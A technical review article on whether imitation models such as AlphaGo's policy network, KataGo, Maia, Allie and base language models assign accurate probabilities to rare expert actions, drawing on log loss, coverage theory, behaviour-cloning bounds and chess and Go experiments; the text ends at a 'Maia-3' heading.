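# Whether imitation models estimate the probabilities of rare expert behaviour accurately

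## What a rare expert probability is and how it can be checked

An imitation model is a computer model that learns to predict what people do. Given a situation, such as a position in a board game or the first half of a text, it assigns a probability to every action a person could take next. Anyone with enough records can check the probabilities of common actions by counting how often people take them. This is harder for rare skilled actions, which are good actions that some expert would take but that seldom appear in the data. Researchers disagree about whether ordinary training gets their probabilities roughly right, whether it misjudges the ones that experts find by calculation, and whether a guaranteed lower bound would be more useful than an accurate estimate.

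The best-known probabilities of this kind come from the board game Go. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the South Korean professional Lee Sedol four games to one. AlphaGo included a neural network that predicted human moves. AlphaGo's move 37 in the second game was so unusual that commentators wondered whether it was a mistake. After the match, Google put the chance of a human playing that move at 1 in 10,000, and gave the same figure for Lee's move 78 in game four, the only game he won.

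Both figures came from AlphaGo itself. In a transcript of the documentary *AlphaGo* on the site Coconote, a team member recalls that the commentators had agreed no human would choose move 37, and that the team then had a "poke around in AlphaGo" and found the figure of 1 in 10,000. In a later scene, the team looks up move 78 and reads out 0.007%, or about 1 in 14,000, which Google presumably rounded to 1 in 10,000. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's head, told BBC radio that the program had given the move a vanishingly small probability, according to the British Go Association's *Google DeepMind Challenge Match* report. Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page still gives 1 in 10,000 for both moves.

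One human playing move 78 is poor evidence that its probability was too low. A Go position offers about 250 legal moves. If each had a probability of 0.007%, they would add up to 1.75%, so even if the model were perfectly calibrated, humans could play a move that improbable in as many as one position in 57. The real share is certainly lower, since a few plausible moves take up most of the probability, but a player makes several hundred moves in a five-game match, and people remember the surprising ones.

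### Where the numbers come from

AlphaGo's network learned by behaviour cloning, which is supervised learning on recorded situations and the actions people took in them. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search*, by Silver, Huang and colleagues, describes the version that DeepMind had revealed two months before the match. They took 29.4 million positions from 160,000 games on KGS, an online Go server, played by people ranked 6 to 9 dan there, then kept a million positions for testing and trained on the rest. For each position the network gave every legal move a probability, and each training step adjusted its weights to raise the logarithm of the probability of the move the human had played. On the test positions, the move the network gave the highest probability matched the human's 57% of the time.

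We can learn almost nothing from that 57% about a move given a probability of 0.0001. It is also unclear whether the team took the 0.0001 from the network's output or from AlphaGo's search, which used a version of that output adjusted with a "softmax temperature" of 0.67. On the usual definition, this adjustment raises each probability to a power of about 1.5 and rescales the results to add up to one, which makes small probabilities smaller. A probability of 0.002 would drop to about 0.0001 before the rescaling. If the 0.0001 came from the search, the network's own estimate may have been something like ten times higher.

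Behaviour cloning minimises log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the action taken. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. The loss is 0.69 nats when the move played had a probability of 0.5, and 9.2 nats when it had a probability of 0.0001. Log loss carries more information than accuracy, the share of correct guesses. Hsueh and Ikeda (2024), in *Is KataGo HumanSL All You Need for Imitating Human Players' Moves*, give the example of a position where eight players in ten choose one move and two choose another. A model that predicts an 80–20 split and a model that predicts 60–40 both score 80% on accuracy because both rank the more popular move first, but the 80–20 model has the lower log loss.

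They also measured a current imitation model, the network that the open-source Go program KataGo trained on human games, using amateur games at each rank. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to the players' actual moves was 0.098 for fairly weak amateurs (16 kyu) and 0.247 for the strongest (9 dan). These correspond to log losses of 2.3 and 1.4 nats per move.

Part of this loss is unavoidable, because people are not fully predictable. Write p for the expert's distribution over actions and q for the model's. The model's expected log loss is then H(p) + D(p‖q). H(p) is the entropy of the expert's own choices, which no model can reduce. The other term is the KL divergence,

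D(p‖q) = Σ p(a) ln [p(a) / q(a)],

the average log ratio of the two probabilities when the expert does the choosing. It is zero only when the distributions agree. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, minimising log loss therefore gives the right probability for every action, however rare.

Swapping the two distributions changes the measure. D(p‖q) is large when the model gives too little probability to things the expert does, and infinite if it gives zero to something the expert sometimes does. D(q‖p) averages over the model's choices, so it is large when the model does things the expert would not. Suppose an expert takes an action once in 10,000 times, and the model gives that action zero probability but otherwise matches the expert. D(p‖q) is then infinite, while D(q‖p) is about 0.0001 nats. A model can therefore score well on D(q‖p) while giving rare expert actions zero probability.

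A base model is a language model that has been trained to predict text but not yet fine-tuned. It is also trained by behaviour cloning, on human writing. The situation is the text so far, and the action is the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it, so an expert's unusual answer can have a tiny probability even when no single word in it is very surprising.

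### What the probability refers to

At its simplest, a figure like 1 in 10,000 could mean how often a population takes an action. For AlphaGo's network, the population was strong players on one server, most of whose games were presumably faster and less important than a publicised match against a machine. Populations also change, so a frequency that is right for one year's players can be wrong for the next year's. The KataGo developer's forum post *KataGo v1.15.x* describes how the human-trained network's predictions for professionals shift sharply between 2017 and 2018 for one early corner invasion, as players learned from the new programs.

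The probability of an action given the exact situation and the person's skill is a different quantity. To estimate it, KataGo's network takes the player's rank as an input, while Maia Chess trained a separate model for each of nine levels of playing strength. In one position from KataGo's *New Human-like Play and Analysis*, the network predicts that a beginner will follow the opponent's last move. For a 9 dan player, the move it rates most likely is a precise strike at a weak point, which analysis confirms is one of the best moves.

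For move 78, these two quantities may have been very far apart. Commentators watched Lee Sedol spend seven or eight minutes on the move, and in the film one of AlphaGo's developers recalls that Lee afterwards called it the only move. If so, the probability that Lee would play it, given those minutes to think, may have been close to one. The network's 0.007% could still have been a fair estimate for the server's players. The same scene of the film describes the figure as the share of humans who would have found the move, which doesn't determine Lee's own chances.

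Nobody can check the probability of a rare move by waiting for the same position to come up again. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examines more than 5.8 million decisions by professional Go players between 1950 and 2021. More than half of the first new moves came before move 10, and by move 21 about 99% of games had departed from every earlier sequence in the data. Moves 37 and 78 come well after that, so any observed frequency for them has to come from other positions that someone has judged comparable.

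*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) defines *missing mass* as the total probability of all outcomes absent from a sample. *Optimal estimation of high-order missing masses, and the rare-type match problem* (2023) traces the problem of estimating it to Alan Turing and Irving Good, who worked at Bletchley Park, the British wartime codebreaking centre, in the 1940s. Their solution, the Good-Turing estimate, is the fraction of the sample made up of outcomes seen exactly once. If 10,000 people face the same decision and 30 of them each do something that nobody else does, the estimated probability that the next person will do something not seen in the sample is 0.3%.

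The estimate works because each observed decision can stand in for a future one. If we remove a decision from the sample and its action doesn't appear in the rest, that action would have been new. The fraction of decisions for which this is true is exactly the share whose action appears only once in the sample.

The estimate gives the total probability of unseen actions but does not divide it among particular ones, so it cannot distinguish a brilliant new move from a blunder. Its error is also bounded in absolute terms, not relative to the probability being estimated. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the worst-case expected squared error between 0.6080/n and 0.6179/n for a sample of n. With 10,000 decisions, that means a typical error of up to 0.8 percentage points, more than twice the 0.3% in the example. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy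 counts* (2014) notes that no estimator of missing mass is consistent without some assumptions about the distribution, and warns against treating everything unseen as impossible.

In Go, the method is also not much help if an outcome is a whole sequence of moves. Nearly every sequence that continues past the opening occurs only once, so the estimate is correct but shows only that the next game will be new too. *Concentration of the missing mass in metric spaces* (2022) extends the estimate to data that never repeat exactly, using the probability that lies farther than a chosen distance from every example in the sample. Someone still has to choose the measure of distance, and two Go positions that differ by a single stone may call for quite different moves.

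### Calibration is not accuracy in each case

A model is calibrated when its probabilities agree with observed frequencies over a pool of cases. For example, people should play about one in 10,000 of the moves to which it gives a probability of 0.0001. Calibration is the natural test when individual positions never recur, but a model can pass it and still be badly wrong in the cases that matter.

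Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.0001 to one strange-looking move in each of 10,000 positions. In 9,999 of them the move is bad and no expert would play it. In the remaining position it wins the game, and every top expert would find it. Experts then play the strange move once in the whole pool, as the model predicts, so the model is perfectly calibrated on these moves even though its probability for the winning move is too low by a factor of 10,000.

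Log loss can in principle expose this. The model loses 9.2 nats in the exceptional position and about one nat over all the others combined, which averages roughly 0.001 nats per position overall. A model that could distinguish the exceptional position from the others would lose nothing. Without that better model for comparison, we can't tell how much of the loss comes from human unpredictability and how much from distinctions the model fails to make.

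The other option is to split the pool into groups and compare averages within each. Hsueh and Ikeda did this with the distance between a move and the opponent's previous one. On their scale, moves by weak amateurs (16 kyu) averaged 6.56, while moves drawn from KataGo's network averaged 11.58. The gap was smaller for 9 dan players, who averaged 8.77 against the network's 10.44. Reweighting the network's probabilities to favour nearby moves raised the geometric mean probability of the players' actual moves by a third at 16 kyu and by about 5% at 9 dan. In one game, the probability of the move a player chose rose from 0.077 to 0.413.

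Some of that gap may reflect missing information more than bad learning, since by their account the network does not take the preceding board positions as input. Whatever the cause, a model trained on a very large number of games still had an error that showed up in a simple average. These moves were fairly common, and the same check needs far more data for moves a thousand times rarer.

### How much data a check needs

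Suppose the true probability of an action is 0.0001. In n comparable decisions, the expected number of occurrences is 0.0001 × n, and the standard error of the count is about the square root of that number. Measuring the probability to within 10% (one standard error) therefore takes about 100 occurrences, or a million decisions. With only 10,000 decisions, there is a 37% chance that the action never occurs. The 71 years of professional games that Shin and colleagues analysed contain fewer than six million decisions in total, and only a small part of them would be comparable with any given striking move.

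Finding a gross error is cheaper. Say the truth is 0.0001 and the model's figure is 0.00001. The extra log loss per decision is

0.0001 × ln(10) + 0.9999 × ln(0.9999 / 0.99999) ≈ 0.00023 − 0.00009 = 0.00014 nats.

After about 21,000 comparable decisions, the expected evidence against the model reaches three nats, or odds of roughly 20 to 1. By then the action should have occurred about twice.

During training, however, 0.00014 nats is very little. It is a ten-thousandth of the 1.4 nats per move that KataGo's network loses when predicting the strongest amateurs, and if the relevant positions make up only one in a thousand of the training data, its contribution to the average loss is a thousand times smaller still. Small improvements on common moves will reduce the loss far more. An error in the other direction, giving the same action a probability of 0.001, adds more loss, about 0.00067 nats,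 because the excess probability has to come from much more common actions. Log loss therefore penalises a tenfold overestimate of a rare action's probability more than a tenfold underestimate. Training still puts some weak pressure on the model to correct the underestimate, since an error of 0.00014 nats that recurs across a million positions adds up to about 140 nats.

Errors of this size matter for safety proposals that select an AI system's actions from a model of human behaviour, called the base distribution, in the hope that what people might plausibly do is safer than what an unrestricted optimiser would find. Quantilizers pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of that distribution, and best-of-N selection keeps the best of N samples. Both can use an expert's rare good idea only as often as the model proposes it. An action with probability 0.0001 has a 63% chance of appearing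 at least once in 10,000 draws, but the chance falls to about 10% if the model assigns it a probability of 0.00001. If the model instead overestimates the probability of a harmful act that people almost never commit, these methods will propose that act more often than their safety argument allows for.

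## The view that likelihood training gives usable probabilities for rare expert acts

The optimistic view is based on the training objective, log loss. Expected log loss is lowest only when the model gives the true probabilities, so statisticians call it a *proper scoring rule*. This holds whether the true probability of an action is a half or one in a million.

Squared error has the same minimum as log loss but barely penalises a model for underestimating rare acts. If experts take an action with probability 0.0001 and the model assigns it a probability of one in a billion, the expected squared error rises by only 0.00000001. The expected log loss rises by about 0.001 nats, and the loss is 20.7 nats each time an expert takes the action. Because log loss penalises such underestimates more heavily, supporters of this view expect the probabilities of rare expert acts to be at least usable,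 meaning high enough that a long search through the model's samples will find those acts.

### What coverage means

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *The Coverage Principle*, make this precise for language models. For an expert distribution p and a model q, they define the coverage profile as

Cov_N(p‖q) = P[ p(y|x) / q(y|x) ≥ N ],

where x is a prompt and y is a response drawn from the expert. It is the share of expert responses that the model underweights by a factor of N or more, so low values are good. Say an expert answers a question in three ways with probabilities 0.6, 0.39 and 0.01, and the model gives them 0.7, 0.2999 and 0.0001. The third answer is too low by a factor of 100. Cov₁₀ is then 0.01 and Cov₁₀₀₀ is zero. KL divergence is the mean of the log ratio over expert responses, while the coverage profile describes its upper tail.

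The factor N corresponds roughly to the number of draws in best-of-N. To see why coverage is necessary, suppose a scorer rewards only the responses the model underweights by a factor of 2N or more, and let s be the expert's total probability of giving one. The model gives one with probability at most s/(2N) per draw, so N draws succeed with probability at most s/2, and best-of-N falls short of the expert by at least s/2. This is the worst case, since on many tasks the model could find another good answer.

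Coverage is also sufficient. If the model underweights at most a share s of expert responses by a factor of M or more, then 2M ln(1/ε) draws bring the expected score, on a scale from 0 to 1, within s + ε of the expert's. This holds when s is at most a half. With M = 1,000 and ε = 0.01, it takes about 9,200 draws.

### What a low average loss guarantees

A simple bound connects coverage to KL divergence. Write r for the ratio p/q. Because r averages to one when the model does the choosing, the KL divergence equals the model's average of r ln r − r + 1, which is never negative. Now keep only the responses where r is at least N, and switch from the model's average to the expert's by dividing by r. Each remaining response contributes ln r − 1 + 1/r, which grows with r and so is at least ln N − 1 + 1/N. Therefore

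Cov_N(p‖q) ≤ D(p‖q) / (ln N − 1 + 1/N).

With a KL divergence of 2 nats and N = 1,000, the bound is 2/5.91, or 34%. Raising N to a million only lowers it to 16%. The bound is also fairly tight. If an expert takes an action 30% of the time and the model gives it 0.03%, the KL divergence is 1.82 nats and the formula gives 31%, close to the actual 30%.

The bound is useless for long texts because the KL divergence adds up over tokens. An excess loss of only 0.01 nats per token comes to 10 nats over 1,000 tokens. The bound for N = 1,000 is then above 100%, and N would have to be about 10⁴⁴ to bring it down to 10%.

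### Why maximum likelihood does better than its average loss

Chen and colleagues' main theorem avoids this by using the fact that training picks the model with the highest likelihood on the data. Suppose a candidate model underweights a share s of expert responses by a factor of at least N. About sn of the n training examples will be such responses, and on each one the candidate's log-likelihood will be at least ln N nats below the true distribution's. To have the higher total, the candidate must make up about sn ln N nats on the other examples, which can happen only by chance. Averaged over possible datasets, the ratio of a wrong model's likelihood to the true distribution's is at most one, so the chance that a given wrong model's log-likelihood is higher by t nats or more is at most e⁻ᵗ. The chance that this happens for at least one wrong model grows with the number of distinct models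 to choose from.

The theorem measures the variety of models with a covering number K(ε), the size of the smallest set of models such that every model in the class agrees with one of them to within ε nats on every response. With probability at least 1 − δ, and up to a constant factor,

Cov_N ≲ (1/ln N) · min over ε of [ln K(ε)/n + ε] + [ln K(c ln N) + ln(1/δ)]/n.

The first term shrinks as N grows. The second, in which c is a small constant, counts only very coarse differences between models. Neither term depends directly on the length of the text. Cross-entropy, the expected log loss over a whole response, can get worse as the text gets longer. Chen and colleagues construct a one-parameter family of models in which any method that picks a model from the family can have a KL divergence of at least H/4n for texts of H tokens. Coverage "generalises faster" than cross-entropy in this sense.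 The theorem leaves its constants unspecified, so it cannot be used to calculate a percentage to compare with the 34%.

In their simplest example, experts take some action with a small probability p, and the model estimates p by counting how often the action appears in n records. If n is well above 1/p, the estimate will almost certainly be at least half the true value. If n is smaller, the action may never appear in the data, in which case maximum likelihood gives it zero probability and the KL divergence is infinite. The coverage profile stays low, but only because experts take the missed action so rarely. With p = 0.0001 and 10,000 records, the model can easily give the action zero probability while Cov_N is no more than 0.0001 for every N. A model can therefore have an excellent coverage profile and still fail completely on the rare acts in question. A neural network can do better than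 counting because it generalises from other situations, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this for any particular rare act.

The problem gets worse when experts are a small part of the data. Chen and colleagues note that if a correct response has a 10% chance in the training data, an uncovered share of ε in the data can become 10ε on the task. By the same rule, if one response in 10,000 is correct, the factor is 10,000, so the uncovered share of the whole dataset would have to be below 0.00005 to guarantee covering even half of the correct responses.

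### The graph experiments

Chen and colleagues tested these ideas on small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, trained to find paths through layered graphs. In one experiment, each graph had eight intermediate layers of four nodes, and most nodes were dead ends. Two layers had two usable nodes each and the rest had one, so there were four valid paths. In 90% of graphs, the demonstrator chose between usable nodes by a rule based on odd and even numbers, and in the other 10% it used the opposite rule. The calculation needed to tell the two kinds of graph apart was too hard for the network to learn.

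Over 50,000 training steps, KL divergence kept falling, but coverage was best about midway and then worsened as the network increasingly favoured the majority rule. For large N, the coverage profile predicted best-of-N success better than KL divergence did. Some of the late decline in coverage may be due to calibration. A network that can't tell the graphs apart minimises its log loss by giving the minority's path 10%, which counts as uncovered for any N up to 10. An even split would cover both paths for every N above two, but its loss would be higher.

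The other experiment used graphs with 8, 16 or 24 intermediate layers. Only one path was valid in 94% of the graphs. In another 5%, half of the layers had two usable nodes, and the demonstrator followed a rule that depended on the whole graph. In the remaining 1%, the demonstrator picked at random among 16 paths. After 40,000 steps on 512,000 examples, the KL divergence had settled at a level proportional to path length, while coverage was about the same at all three lengths.

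This supports the theorem, but the reason is less encouraging. The network never learned the rule for the hard 5%, the responses that the demonstrator found by a long calculation. If it guessed evenly among the valid paths there, it would give the demonstrator's path a probability of 1/16 with 8 layers and 1/4,096 with 24. The contribution to the KL divergence would triple, from 0.14 to 0.42 nats, but for any N up to 16, the coverage profile would count the same 5% as lost in both cases.

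### Changes that could improve coverage

Chen and colleagues also propose several changes to training and sampling, and prove most of their benefits for simplified language models with fixed features. When such models are trained with ordinary stochastic gradient descent, which adjusts the weights after each example or small batch, the share of responses left uncovered can grow with text length. Rescaling the gradients to limit the size of each update removes this dependence, as does letting the model keep taking small training steps on its own text while it generates. When a student model learns from a teacher whose exact probabilities are available, Chen and colleagues recommend cutting off each text where the accumulated disagreement between the two models reaches about ln N.

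Chen and colleagues' most practical proposal is a tournament for choosing among saved versions of a model. Developers usually keep the version with the lowest log loss on held-out data. Chen and colleagues instead compare each version with every rival, count the held-out examples to which the rival gives at least N times as much probability, and choose the version whose highest count is lowest. This does not require the expert's true probabilities, which nobody knows. On the graph task, it picked better versions for best-of-N than choosing by lowest KL divergence did. Because the method only compares versions with each other, it would not detect an expert move that every version misses.

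### Behaviour cloning over many steps

Researchers used to think that behaviour cloning had a more basic flaw. One small error takes the imitator into a situation that the expert never met, where it makes more errors, and the standard analysis found that the damage could grow with the square of the number of steps. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that much of this came from analysing the wrong loss. With log loss, behaviour cloning is maximum likelihood estimation over entire sequences of actions. If the expert is one of K candidate policies, then after n demonstrations, with probability at least 1 − δ,

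Σ (√p − √q)² ≤ 2 ln(K/δ) / n,

where the sum runs over all possible sequences. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, another measure of how far apart two distributions are, and the right side does not contain the number of steps. When the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the imitator's shortfall in reward is at most four times this distance, multiplied by the largest possible total reward. For experts who vary their choices, the shortfall shrinks more slowly, with the square root of n. In a simulated walking task and an Atari game, Foster and colleagues found that imitators did no worse relative to the expert when the task was longer.

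Unlike the coverage theorem, this bound has explicit constants. For a model with 1,000 parameters of 32 bits each and 10 million demonstrations, the squared distance is at most about 0.0044. Each response that the model underweights by a factor of 1,000 or more adds at least 94% of its expert probability to that distance, so such responses can make up at most 0.47% of what the expert does. That is far better than 34%, but the model could still underweight an act with a probability of 0.0001 by that much. For a model with a billion parameters, the bound would rule nothing out until there were more than 22 billion independent demonstrations. Real networks learn from far fewer, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that covering numbers are also conservative for modern models.

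The result also assumes that the model class contains the expert, which is often false in practice. The KataGo network, for example, does not take a player's remaining clock time as input. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, proved that the error can then depend on sequence length again. If the best available model is at a squared distance of ε² from the expert, training with log loss can select one whose squared distance is of order ε²H for sequences of H steps. They also proved that no training objective that adds up losses token by token can avoid this in general. Coverage can also suffer. Chen and colleagues give a case with two models, one of which is within a factor of e of the truth on every response. Maximum likelihood still picks the other at least a quarter of the time, which leaves some expert responses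 uncovered.

Human records also contain slips. In *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need*, Sriraman, Liu and colleagues (2026) study an expert whose every action has some chance of being replaced by noise. They prove that the data needed to match the noise-free expert by cloning recorded demonstrations alone can grow exponentially with the number of steps. If each step has a 1% chance of a harmful slip, only about one 1,000-step performance in 23,000 is flawless. A perfect imitator would reproduce that frequency, which is accurate for the people in the data but far too low as an estimate of what they could do at their best.

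Records of what experts did also show little about what else they could have done. *PAC Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) points out that a demonstration certifies one correct answer and gives no information about the rest. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows how this can make maximum likelihood fail. For example, there may be two hypotheses, one in which only answer 0 is ever correct and one in which both 0 and 1 always are. If the first is true, every demonstration shows 0, which fits both hypotheses. On a new question, a maximum-likelihood model that allows any mixture of answers correct under either hypothesis may wrongly answer 1.

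They find that a weaker form of coverage still holds. If the model spreads its probability evenly over the answers it predicts are correct, and there are never more than k of these, then with enough demonstrations it gives some correct answer a probability of at least 1/k on nearly every question. For essays or proofs, k can be extremely large, so the guaranteed probability can be extremely small.

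All of this concerns discrete actions, such as moves or words. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization* (2026) notes that log loss can't be used to imitate an expert who always takes the same action in a given situation.

### Rare correct answers in repeated samples

Repeated sampling tests the optimistic view more directly. Researchers draw k answers to each problem and report pass@k, the share of problems with at least one correct answer. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) gives results for 120 problems from the AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition. One base model scored 10.3% with a single sample, 31.0% with 16 and 61.6% with 256. Another went from 19.8% to 68.3%. Doubling the first model's samples from 128 to 256 added nine percentage points, mostly from problems it solves about once in a few hundred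 attempts.

Lucky guesses inflate these figures. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one 23% of the time. Oh, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training*, avoided this by using tasks that require a series of actions, with checks on the intermediate steps. On WebShop, a simulated online shop, eight base models solved an average of 9.7% of tasks in one attempt and 49% within 32 attempts. The models needed a simple prompt and a lenient reading of their commands. The largest Gemma 4 base model tested solved 87.6% of the tasks at least once in 128 attempts, but it solved none of them in every attempt.

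Factual questions show a similar pattern. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) compares models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model on rewards for its own answers, and finds that the gap between them narrows substantially by 256 samples. Many of the correct answers were already in the tail of the original model's distribution. Where such answers are almost absent, reinforcement learning has little to reward. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026), a model that had first learned the correct derivation for one AIME problem reached about 85% on it after reinforcement learning, while the unmodified model stalled near 10%. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) leaves open whether good coverage lasts through that training.

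In contrast, *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) reports that on a set of programming problems, a model trained with reinforcement learning stayed about 10% ahead of the model it started from, up to 1,024 samples. However, the starting model had already learned from another model's answers, so it was not a base model.

These experiments show that base models often give correct answers a probability of one in a few hundred rather than zero. They don't show that this probability is right, because they don't compare it with how often people answer correctly. When a model solves a problem once in 300 attempts, its probability is too low by a factor of 150 if the people whose writing it learned from would solve the problem half the time, but exactly right if only one in 300 of them could solve it. Pass@k also counts a correct answer however the model reached it. Chen and colleagues treat this as a separate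 and weaker kind of coverage, since a model can often produce the expert's answer while giving the expert's reasoning almost no probability.

### Acts that experts would never take

Coverage is an average over what experts do, so it places almost no limit on what else the model might do. A model that imitates the expert perfectly half the time and otherwise writes nonsense gives every expert response half its proper probability, so Cov_N is zero for every N above two. The nonsense raises log loss by 0.69 nats per response, but this increase shrinks quickly as the errors become rarer. A model that puts 1% of its probability on things no expert would do adds only 0.01 nats, and one that gives a single harmful act a probability of 0.0001 adds 0.0001 nats.

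The Hellinger bound limits how much probability the model can give to acts the expert would never take, because all of that probability is added to the squared distance. In the example with 1,000 parameters, the bound still allows such acts a total probability of 0.44%, which is 44 times the probability of that harmful act. For safety schemes that select from the model's outputs, an error of this size could matter more than a missing good idea.

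Even for acts that experts take, being within a factor of N is a loose standard. A response that an expert gives half the time still counts as covered at N = 1,001 if the model gives it a probability of 1 in 2,000. Best-of-N can make up for this with more draws, provided its scorer recognises the good response. But anyone who reads the model's probability as an estimate of what the expert would do will be wrong by a factor of 1,000.

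If Lee Sedol was nearly certain to play move 78, the probability AlphaGo gave it would be too low by a factor of about 14,000, and the move would fail even this standard. But one such failure among all his moves in the match would add well under 1% to the uncovered share of his play.

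## The view that imitators misjudge what experts find by calculation

A strong player who thinks for several minutes before a move, as Lee Sedol did before move 78, spends much of that time calculating. The player imagines a move, works out the opponent's best replies, and continues until one line looks better than the others. An ordinary imitation model has to produce its probabilities in a single pass through a fixed number of layers, which may not be enough to find a move that depends on a long calculation. The model would then give too little probability to the expert's move and too much to a natural-looking mistake.

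For example, a network may be unable to distinguish between 100 positions in which capturing a pawn looks natural. In 99 of them the capture is good and experts make it, but in the other it loses the queen four moves later, so experts retreat instead. The network minimises its log loss by giving the capture a probability of 99% in all 100 positions, including the one where no expert would play it.

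Training rewards a network for learning to tell such positions apart, so theory alone can't settle how often this happens, and it could be rare. Carlson (2026) recounts in *Matilda* that the psychologist Adriaan de Groot found that chess masters calculate little more than weaker players, and that William Chase and Herbert Simon attributed the masters' advantage to perceiving which moves to consider. If most expertise is recognition, a single pass through the network could capture most of it.

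Chess and Go are well suited to testing this view because huge numbers of games are recorded and each player has a measured strength. In chess this is usually an Elo rating, which is computed from game results. A player rated 200 points above an opponent can expect to score about 76% of the points, and one rated 400 points above about 91%.

### Adding search to an imitator

The first Maia models seemed to show that calculation didn't matter for predicting human moves. In *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior*, McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg (2020) trained nine networks, each on 12 million games from Lichess, a free chess site, between players in a single 100-point rating band from 1100 to 1999. The networks' top choices matched up to 52.9% of human moves, compared with 46% for the best engine tested. Adding a short search lowered the networks' accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points, so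 the researchers left it out. Good moves were also easier to predict than bad ones, but many good moves, such as recapturing a piece, are obvious and need no calculation.

Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, got the opposite result by keeping the search closer to the imitator. Their search explores one line of play at a time. At each position along the line, it follows the move *a* with the highest value of

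Q(a) + c · τ(a) · √N / (n(a) + 1).

Q(a) is the average result of the lines tried so far that begin with *a*, from −1 for a loss to 1 for a win, and τ(a) is the imitator's probability for *a*. n(a) is the number of times the search has tried *a*, and N is the total number of tries. The second term steers the search towards moves that humans are likely to play, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. The constant c sets the imitator's weight. The same human-trained network estimates who will win at the end of each line, so the search uses no superhuman engine.

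The share of tries each move receives becomes the new prediction, π. It approximately maximises

Σ Q(a) π(a) − λ D(τ‖π), with λ = c/√N,

which trades the expected result against the KL divergence from the imitator's distribution. The solution is π(a) = λτ(a) / (α − Q(a)), where α is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Suppose the imitator gives 95% to a natural move and 5% to a move that requires calculation, and the search finds that the natural move leads to an expected score of 30% and the other to 60%. With c = 2 and 49 tries, the second move's probability rises from 5% to about 57%. If the two moves had turned out equally good, it would have stayed at 5%.

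Search of this kind improved predictions in both games. With c = 2, the accuracy of Maia's 1900 model on players at its own level rose from 53.2% to 54.3%, and that of a Go network trained on professional games from 57.8% to 58.5%. The best settings reduced average log loss from 1.440 to 1.418 nats in chess and from 1.388 to 1.359 in Go, so the predicted probabilities improved overall, as well as the top choice. When Jacob and colleagues let the search depart too far from the imitator, with c = 0.5, accuracy fell below that of the network alone, which may help explain the earlier failure.

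Stronger players and players with more time presumably calculate more, and search added more for both groups, which fits the view that imitators misjudge what experts find by calculation. Search added only 0.2 percentage points at a rating of 1100, compared with 1.1 at 1900. Among players rated 1900, it added 0.8 points in three-minute games and 2.2 points in games where each player had fifteen minutes plus fifteen seconds per move.

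The effect on playing strength was much larger. A perfect imitator of 1900-rated players would make their mistakes as often as they do, so it should play at roughly their level. Jacob and colleagues judged that Maia's 1900 model fell hundreds of Elo points short, except perhaps in very fast games. Adding search with c = 2 let the same model score 88% against the version without search. This is a difference of about 350 Elo points, but average log loss changed by about 0.02 nats per move. A few badly misjudged moves can lose many games while hardly affecting the average log loss.

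This search rarely tries extremely improbable moves, though. If the likelier moves all look about equally good, a move with probability p is first tried only after roughly 1/p tries. In a search of 50 tries, a move to which the imitator gives much less than 2% will usually not be tried at all. The gains must come mostly from moves to which the imitator already gave a fairly high probability, so they are little evidence of errors in probabilities around 0.0001.

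### Allie's games against people

A perfect imitator should play evenly against the people it imitates. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* by having versions of their model, Allie, play online. Allie is a transformer with 355 million parameters, trained on 91 million fast ("blitz") Lichess games. It uses the players' ratings and all previous moves to predict a human's next move and thinking time. One version samples moves directly from the predicted distribution. Another also searches 50 lines per move, and a third searches 50 lines on average, varying the number with the predicted thinking time.

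Zhang and colleagues tested versions of Allie in 7,483 games against 2,412 people. They grouped opponents into 200-point rating bands and compared each version's performance rating with its opponents' ratings in each band. The greedy version in the table always plays the move to which Allie assigns the highest probability for a player rated 2500.

| Version | Average gap (Elo) | Largest gap (Elo) | Performance against 2500-rated players |
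|---|---|---|---|
| Maia, nearest rating | 146 | 336 | 2138 |
| Allie, sampling | 127 | 351 | 2136 |
| Allie, greedy | 328 | 677 | 2260 |
| Allie, fixed search | 80 | 166 | 2318 |
| Allie, adaptive search | 49 | 95 | 2528 |

Sampling from Allie's distribution worked well against weak players, but its performance against players rated 2500 was 364 points too low. Allie's most probable moves must include mistakes that players of that strength avoid, because the greedy version, which plays only the most probable move, was still 240 points too low. Sampling can add further mistakes, since a model that gives slightly too much probability to each of many blunders will eventually play one.

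Adaptive search removed the shortfall but raised overall accuracy only from 55.7% to 55.9%. Zhang and colleagues call this "skill calibration", but it concerns results, not the probabilities of individual moves. A program could match its opponents' strength while making quite different mistakes. The opponents also knew they were playing a bot, which may have changed how they played.

Zhang and colleagues also report that Allie's top choice was right for 74.3% of castling moves, 70.4% of en passant captures (a special pawn capture), 86.9% of pawn promotions and 92.0% of moves that repeated a position for the third time. Adaptive search made no clear difference to any of these. Such moves are rare across a whole game but often obvious when they become possible. A player whose pawn can safely become a queen will nearly always promote it, so the 86.9% is little evidence of how well Allie predicts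 moves that are improbable in their own positions.

### Maia-3

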